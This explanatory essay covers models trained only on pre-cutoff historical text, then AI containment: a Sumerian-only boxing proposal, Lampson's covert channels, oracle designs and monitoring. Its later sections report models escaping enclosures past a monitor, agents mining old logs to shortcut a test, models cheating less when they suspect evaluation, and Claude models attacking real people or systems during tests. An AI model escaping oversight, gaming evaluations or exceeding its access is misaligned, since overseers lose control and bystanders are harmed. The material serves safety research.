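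To measure the effect of training on old text, the researchers trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but much worse on general knowledge. About half of the overall gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. They attribute much of the rest to the subjects that old books cover and to bad transcription. Software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes, and a model trained on its raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. More accurate modern software didn't solve the problem because it sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text.

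### Later facts that got past the cutoff

Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt when asked who was president of the United States in 1936. A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed this, since Roosevelt had just won a second term as governor of New York. But Talkie also listed laws from his presidency, such as the Agricultural Adjustment Act, though it got some of the dates wrong. Nobody could have worked out the names of those laws from what was known in 1930. Levine and colleagues attributed the answer to imperfect filtering of the training text, and found that Talkie could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

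Facts from after the cutoff date can get into the training text when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a later editor adds an introduction or a footnote. Levine and colleagues trained a program to detect documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some of them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trains models on Polish text from before 1918, calls the date of an old work a "metadata claim" that researchers have to audit before they rely on it.

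*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. The model nevertheless produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The paper traced both leaks to the library catalogue, which listed some journals under the year they began, so the training data could include volumes published decades later if the journal was founded before 1913.

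A model can also pick up modern ideas when its developers teach it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and write practice chats, and a smaller version of Talkie spoke in "listicles" after this training. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, limiting each answer in their training examples to common function words and words from a passage printed before the cutoff.

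They then described 1,744 historical events to several models and asked what each event was and when it happened. An answer counted as correct if it added accurate information to the description, even if the year was wrong. The last column of the table gives scores on simple school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%. For these, they used versions of the models without conversational training.

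| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | not tested | not tested | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | not tested | not tested | 77% |

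The leakage figures are low partly because the models recall so few events, even from the period their training text covers. TypewriterLM could describe only a fifth of the events from that period. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, its leakage figure of 0.6% would mean that about 3% of later events had got into its training text. The same calculation gives nearly 2% for Talkie. These estimates are rough because they rest on about seven answers from TypewriterLM and nine from Talkie, some of which could be lucky guesses from the description. But a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one, which would make it harder to recall and mean that the true share is higher.

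A better model would reveal more of the leaked information. Before its conversational training, Talkie described only 8.8% of the earlier events and 0.3% of the later ones. Most of that knowledge must already have been in the model, but this version rarely produced it when asked.

### Why these models' failures are hard to interpret

The last column of the table shows how weak the models are. GPT-2 XL, a small OpenAI model from 2019, beats both GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM on school science. Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but does only slightly better. A model that struggles with school science would probably not discover quantum theory even if the clues in its training text were sufficient, so we can't tell from its failure what a strong reasoner could infer from the same text.

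The obvious remedy is a larger model, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An earlier cutoff leaves less text. mhla's *GPT-1905* describes a sister model to GPT-1900 that had only about 40 billion tokens, even though it used newspapers as well as books.

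Levine and colleagues hoped to release a stronger model in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described Talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. The newer models extend the method to other languages, which often have less text available. The Polish collection has 3.1 billion words, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840.

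Telling a strong modern model to forget everything after 1911 is no substitute for training one only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* reports that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when a later event bears only indirectly on the question. A model might avoid mentioning general relativity and still start from the assumptions that lead to it.

Modern models can nevertheless sound convincing as writers from the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. It first compared the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers with the probability it assigned to wrong or anachronistic ones, and Talkie scored highest. On questions about missing passages, Talkie assigned the authentic text a higher probability than the alternatives 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2%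 for its modern counterpart.

The order reversed when the models had to write their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 96% of the questions on knowledge and inference correctly, compared with 23% for the conversational version of Talkie. GPT-6 Astra was also better at matching the style of a particular decade. Talkie was trained on text from the whole period but had not learned to tell its decades apart as well, and its answers sounded about 13 years too modern on average.

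Talkie's training therefore gave it a view of the past that its twin lacks. But Talkie reasons too poorly for the Einstein test, and GPT-6 Astra, which reasons much better, already had the answer in its training data.

### How much text a person needs

Another way to get a stronger model from old text would be to have it learn more from each page, as people seem to do. Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day would take in about 260 million words by the age of 36, Einstein's age when he completed general relativity. Talkie's training text was about a thousand times as long.

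In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others debated how much more data models need than people, and whether the comparison is fair. A language model starts from random numbers, while a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, plays the role of both evolution and childhood. It would then be fairer to compare how quickly a human student and a trained model learn something new, as Gemini did with the Kalamang examples.

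The comparison with evolution accounts for only part of the gap. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold at most about six billion bits. Talkie's parameters take up about 208 billion bits if each is stored in 16 bits. Evolution also could not have put facts about electricity or English into the genome, so a child has to learn them from experience. But it could supply a good way of learning and some useful assumptions about objects, space and other people.

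People also learn from sight, touch and their own experiments, so a person gets much more data than 260 million words. Sight can't be essential, though, because people born blind also learn language and physics.

If evolution's main contribution was a better way of learning, that method fits into less than a gigabyte, and AI researchers might find something comparable. A model that learned as efficiently as a person could get far more out of the same archive. The weakness of today's models would then be a poor guide to how much a date cutoff, or any other limit on training data, restricts what a model can work out.

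### Giving models unfamiliar laws to discover

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by inventing a world whose laws aren't in any book. Zhang describes a July 2026 experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues. They gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws and checked whether it had found the law of gravity. The model had learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different incorrect law for each system.

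In this case the data were plentiful and a single simple law explained all of them. The model failed because it learned separate rules that worked well enough in each case. That is a fault in how this model learned, and another system might not share it. In May, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan sees real conceptual progress in that result too. The system mostly combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, but it also introduced some small new abstractions. Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally unable to form new premises now looks harder to defend, though mathematics, unlike physics, needs no new data.

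ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has built a similar test for the strongest current models. An AI agent investigates a simulated world and has to work out its hidden rules before time runs out. In the version called the Albert Benchmark, each model gets three attempts per world and only the best one counts, so the results measure a model's best performance rather than its typical performance.

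This removes the confound that weakens the historical experiments, because the agents are capable and the rules are new to them. But information can still leak. In early runs, some agents could see old logs or shared folders and sometimes searched them for earlier attempts instead of experimenting. ARIA concluded that "capable agents will use any information channel the environment makes available".

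## Containing an AI by limiting what it knows

ARIA's agents found the old logs because their enclosure had a gap. A developer might use *containment*, or boxing, to limit what a system can learn, what it can do or communicate, or both. One unusual proposal would use a dead language as a barrier between the system and everyone else.

### A scientist that reads only Sumerian

*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, a LessWrong post, imagines a developer who wants an AI system to help design medicines but not to use its other abilities, such as talking people into things or designing biological weapons. The plan has three parts:

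1. The developer translates a large scientific corpus into Sumerian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia. A "scientist" model trains on this text and nothing else, inside a secure enclosure.
2. A less capable model, the "reporter", learns to translate Sumerian into English, but only when the text is about medical research.
3. People deal with the scientist only through the reporter.

The proposal has two aims. The first is to make manipulation harder, because the scientist would have to trick the reporter before it could trick a person. The second is to limit the damage if the scientist escaped. It would have trouble deceiving people online, and it would leave traces, since hardly anyone writes Sumerian there outside the study of ancient texts. Even English translated from Sumerian might have recognisable quirks.

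They chose Sumerian because it died out about 4,000 years ago, has no known relatives, and probably has fewer than 1,000 fluent readers, but enough text survives to train a translation program. They admit they spent about two hours researching the language, and they would settle for Latin or an invented language.

The paper offers this plan as one layer of protection among several, and as an example of how developers can use their control over training to leave out an ability that society is badly defended against. It doesn't vouch for this exact plan, and it limits the goal to "controlling risk from human-level AGI, not superintelligence".

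They cite the Native American languages that armies used to disguise their messages in both world wars as a precedent. But an enemy who intercepted those messages had only a limited amount of an unfamiliar language and little else to compare it with, like a scholar reading Linear A. The scientist would be in that position only if it saw very little English.

### How strong the language barrier would be

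Almost none of the training text would be real Sumerian. Archaeologists have catalogued about 143,000 Sumerian tablets. Even if each one held 1,000 words, which few do, they would total 143 million words. Language models are often trained on trillions of tokens (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, *Common Corpus*, 2026), so a program would have to translate nearly all the training text from modern languages.

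Translating the modern web into Sumerian weakens the barrier, because unsupervised translation works best when both collections of text are large and describe the same things in similar ways. Real Sumerian tablets have little in common with the modern web, but the translated corpus would have the same content. Machine translation might also preserve some English sentence structure. If the translators borrowed modern terms such as "paracetamol" instead of inventing Sumerian ones, each borrowed word would help the system match the two languages.

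The scientist's Sumerian corpus would also give it a very good idea of what English texts are likely to say, because the Sumerian and English texts describe the same world. The barrier's strength therefore depends on how much English the scientist can read.

Suppose the scientist has to match 5,000 common English words with 5,000 Sumerian ones. There are 5000! ways to do this, so picking the right one takes about 54,000 bits. If every word of running English supplied one usable bit, a rough lower limit on the text needed would be 54,000 words, the length of a short novel.

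A real system would need far more, because words don't match one to one and it would have to search for the right matching. Zheng's systems translated poorly between English and Basque, which, like Sumerian, has no known relatives. But those were ordinary translation networks, and a model that can design medicines might be able to reason about an unfamiliar text as Ventris did. The open web has so much English that such a model would probably overcome the barrier before long.

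If the scientist sees no English at all, the barrier is much stronger. Nothing in a purely Sumerian corpus determines whether English speakers call a dog "dog" or "chien", so no amount of intelligence could work it out. The language barrier therefore helps most while the enclosure is intact. It weakens once the scientist is outside and surrounded by English, which is when the authors' second aim becomes relevant.

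The barrier also hides less about people than it might seem to. The authors describe the corpus as scientific but expect the translations to cover the "huge diversity of subjects" in ordinary training data. A model trained on them would know a great deal about psychology, politics and computer security, even without sharing a language with people. A corpus restricted to chemistry and medicine would hide more from it.

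### Objections to the Sumerian plan

One commenter on the post asked what would happen when the model wrote code or mathematics. A developer could translate programming keywords such as "if" into Sumerian, but mathematical notation is the same in every language, and pictures need no language. The commenter suggested scrambling the scientist's images and having the reporter restore only those relevant to medicine. The commenter thought engineers could solve such problems with enough resources.

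Shared notation would also weaken the barrier in the other direction, since shared digits helped Fu and colleagues' small model connect English with Chinese. But a scientist without digits or formulas would be much less useful.

A second objection is that using Sumerian would make the scientist harder to oversee. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and overseers can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. If the scientist reasoned in Sumerian, overseers would see only a translation, which would lose some of the detail. The commenter who raised this objection thought it would probably outweigh everything else for models that do most of their reasoning in writing, and that developers of such models should just use English.

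A reply, apparently from one of the authors, agreed that this was a major drawback and suggested a slightly smarter reporter that could also answer questions about the scientist's reasoning. This would help, but overseers would depend even more on a model whose work hardly anyone could check. Few readers of Sumerian know pharmacology, and none would know the newly invented words. A bad translation can also read well, as GPT-4's version of the Santali railway article did.

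The same commenter thought that an obscure modern language such as Welsh would give most of the benefits at a lower cost. The reply was that Sumerian has no online community for a model to exploit, although an escaped model would probably have translation software anyway. Another reader asked how far a company using the method would fall behind its competitors, but nobody answered. The cost could be considerable because the language affects the whole main training run, and one estimate in the discussion was that costs might double.

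The most basic objection, raised by a commenter, is that a model with superhuman abilities in physics and planning would be very dangerous even if it never learned to read a human language, because persuading people is only one way to advance a plan. The proposal's restriction to human-level systems answers part of this objection. But a human-level system can also break into computers, and the language barrier does little to stop that.

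Another commenter worried that the scientist might give medical instructions with side effects that served a hidden goal. This may be the hardest problem for the plan, because the reporter filters by subject, medicine is the permitted subject, and the developer built the system to get medical advice that people would follow.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists worked on containment long before AI systems were capable enough to need it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer can prevent the program from reading anything it shouldn't, but must also stop it from passing the data it does read to the program's owner. Lampson called this the *confinement problem*. Such leaks are especially hard to deal with because they usually leave no evidence, unlike a wrong answer.

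Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* are files or other memory that the program can write to and somebody else can read.
- *Legitimate channels* exist for another purpose but can carry extra information. The owner has to receive a bill, for example, and the amount could encode part of the data.
- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. One is the program's effect on how fast the rest of the computer runs.

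A program that never interacts with any other program can't leak, but Lampson considered this rule impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. The alternative was to let the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down so that its timing revealed nothing. Enforcing this might take a lot of resources, so for customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested just limiting how many bits a channel could carry. Restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it would take much more work.

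Limiting how many bits can leak works well when the customer's only concern is secrecy. If a confidential file contains a million bits and only ten can leak, most of the file stays secret. But Lampson thought it unlikely that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, so a customer could never be sure of having limited them all.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) applied the confinement problem to AI, taking up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how to "leakproof" an advanced system. He proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure but expected only that it might delay harm while people benefited from the system. He also classified types of communication by how much information they share and introduced the idea of questions that are safe to ask.

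Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, described containment as a tool for testing systems while developers work on making them safe in other ways, and "not a long-term solution for AI safety". They found that every major product for isolating software had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They also pointed out that disconnecting the computer from the internet does not protect the tests or the monitoring from the system itself. They therefore wanted several different barriers, so that a fault in one would not defeat the containment.

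More recent tests confirm that how well an enclosure works depends on the model inside it. The Chinese news site ifeng describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models tried to escape simulated enclosures, watched by a monitor that had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the cases where escape required the most complicated actions.

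### Oracles that only answer questions

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with a system this restricted. Even if the system were perfectly enclosed, its answers would still reach people, who act on them.

The best-known evidence that talking to a contained AI is dangerous comes from a role-playing game. One person plays the AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out, using only typed messages. Yudkowsky played the AI in five games, each lasting at least two hours, and Justin Corwin played it in 26. Between them, they won many of these games. The games show that a determined person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper, but Yudkowsky never published the conversations from his games,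 and nothing real was at stake. The results are weak evidence of how often trained staff with strict procedures would give in.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs that might be safe even if the oracle wants to escape and at least one possible message would persuade people to release it.

The *counterfactual oracle* can give answers of any length, but it gets a reward only when nobody reads them:

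1. People ask about something that the world will later reveal, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. Normally, they shut the oracle down as soon as it has answered, give it no reward, and then read the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

If F is the true value and o the oracle's answer, the reward is

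R = I × S(F, o),

where S is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. I equals 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. A manipulative answer gains the oracle nothing, because it can influence people only when I is 0. The oracle doesn't know whether anyone will read a given answer, so it does best by always predicting what would happen if nobody did.

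Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Hidden predictions had no effect on profits, but a published prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. It had learned to predict the profit a company would make if nobody saw the prediction, while investors cared about the profit it would make after they saw it.

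Their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, has to choose its answer from a short list that people have checked in advance. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The designers could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

Both designs rely on the oracle caring only about the reward its designers specified for the current question. Developers can't yet guarantee that a system will behave as they intend, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The low-bandwidth design has an advantage here because even a badly trained oracle can only choose answers from a short list.

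### Counting bits in and bits out

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. The table compares this with other messages, assuming that English carries 1.5 bits per letter and that a token averages four letters.

| Information | Direction | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | Out | 1 |
| A choice from a list of 1,024 answers | Out | 10 |
| Which living person is asking | In | 33 |
| A 500-word page of English | Out | 3,750 |
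| A trillion tokens of training text | In | 6 trillion |

The figure for a yes-or-no answer holds only if nothing else about the reply varies. If the oracle can also decline to answer, there are three possible replies, and each reply can carry up to 1.6 bits. The timing of the reply can carry information too, which is why Lampson's rules might require slowing a program down.

Small answers also add up. An operator who asks 100 yes-or-no questions a day receives up to 36,500 bits in a year, or about ten pages of English. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but they need a ten-bit answer. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is fine if they can check the first half before asking for the second, but otherwise two individually harmless halves might form a dangerous message together.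 An oracle that cares about its rewards over many questions raises the same concern.

Even a single bit can do a lot of harm. A smoke alarm sends one bit, and it can empty a building because the people inside have already decided to leave when it goes off. Similarly, if a health ministry asks an oracle whether a new drug is safe and plans to give it to a million people if the answer is "yes", a false "yes" exposes a million people to an unsafe drug. One bit is enough because the question and the ministry's plans already determine what a "yes" will lead to.

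An oracle limited to b bits of output can give at most 2^b different answers. If the people asking the question have tied a course of action to each answer, the worst the oracle can do is pick the most harmful one. The possible harm therefore depends on the actions those people chose as well as on the number of bits. Some answers also help cause what they predict. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push up its price.

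The limit is still useful, because people can check a short list. A committee could go through 1,024 possible answers and ask what would happen if each were false, but it couldn't do this for the roughly 2^3750 possible pages of English. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on whether people hear it, and questions that split into parts that people can verify one at a time.

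Language models usually start with far more information than the humans in *That Alien Message*, who had to work out their captors' psychology from a few pictures. An ordinary training set describes how companies and governments work, how people argue, and what makes them trust a stranger. It may also include papers and forum posts about containment, and perhaps the writings of the people who will run the system, so a model can learn about its developers' psychology before anyone asks it a question.

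Some AI systems have little information about people. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules, which contain nothing about who wrote them. A system trained only on formal proofs would have similarly little, though the choice of theorems might reveal what its users found interesting. Limiting training data in this way reliably keeps a system from learning facts that the data don't determine, and it suits work that doesn't require information about people.

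Most of the work people want from an oracle requires it to know about them. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could infer what its users wanted to know from the list of permitted answers alone. They treat this as an advantage, because an oracle "sufficiently smart and knowledgeable about us and our future reactions" could answer subtle questions. An oracle that knows less about people is less able to manipulate them, but also less able to understand what they need.

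Between these extremes, a developer can try to hide particular facts about the enclosure. Babcock and colleagues suggest hiding the details of a system's *tripwires*, devices that shut it down if it appears to be doing something dangerous. They want developers to identify such sensitive information in advance, including anything a system could use to manipulate the staff. A capable system that knows how developers generally work could probably infer that it has tripwires. Arbitrary details, such as which file a particular tripwire watches, would be harder to infer if nothing the system can see depends on them.

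### Models that suspect a test

Containment for testing is of limited use if the system behaves well only because it knows it is being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to ifeng, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told about a monitor. These findings support the advice to keep monitoring details secret.

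The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how well it can distinguish tests from real use. If the rate were also 96% in real use, the suspicion would not help distinguish the two. Researchers would need to compare the rates in both settings to measure that ability. They would also need to know whether the suspicion changes the model's behavior.

Anthropic has tried to measure that second part. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company uses tools that examine a model's internal activity, then scores whether the model treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. By that standard, 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2 showed evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how much the model's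 behaviour changed or in which direction.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The figure fell to 7% when the prompt opened by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. But if it holds more widely, tests that the model recognises will make it look more honest than it is.

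Models also draw wrong conclusions about whether a situation is real. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

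In other cases, people had given the model false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the open internet.

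Keeping a system uncertain about its situation can therefore have a downside. A model that can't tell a test from reality may treat real people as part of the test, especially if developers have often put it in simulations. Anthropic asks Claude to act as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test, which would solve the problem if Claude reliably did so. Better information might not be enough, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.
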